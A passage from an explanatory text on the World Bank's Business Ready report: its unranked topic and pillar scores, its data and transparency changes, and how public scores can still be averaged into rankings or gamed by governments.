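An organisation can also publish separate results without combining them into an overall score. The World Bank does this in Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, and publishes no overall ranking. The first edition, in October 2024, covered 50 economies and ten topics, such as starting a business, taxation and insolvency. It scored each economy from 0 to 100 on each topic and on three "pillars": the quality of regulations, the public services that support them, and how efficiently both work in practice.

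The Bank also changed how it collects and protects the data. Doing Business relied mainly on experts' answers. Business Ready combines these with surveys of firms, which can reveal a permit procedure that is quick on paper but slow in practice. The Bank publishes its methods, its rules for approving data, and data detailed enough for outsiders to recalculate the scores, so a late change that raised one country's score would be easier to find. A government could still press local experts to give false answers, which recalculation can't detect.

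Leaving out the overall rank removes the number that China's officials complained about, but people can still rank countries because the scores are public and the Bank itself names the leaders on each pillar. In the first edition, Hungary led on regulations, Estonia on public services and Singapore on efficiency. Rwandan news outlets soon celebrated third place in the world for efficiency, although the comparison included only 50 economies. Anyone can also average the three pillar scores and publish an overall ranking, using equal weights that the Bank never endorsed.

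A government can't aim all its reforms at one formula if readers weight the pillars differently, but if most readers settle on the simple average, that average becomes the new target. Each pillar score is also a composite, so governments can still look for the easiest way to raise it. A shop can also publish success, compliance and saving separately, but a buyer who needs only one agent still has to decide how much each difference matters.
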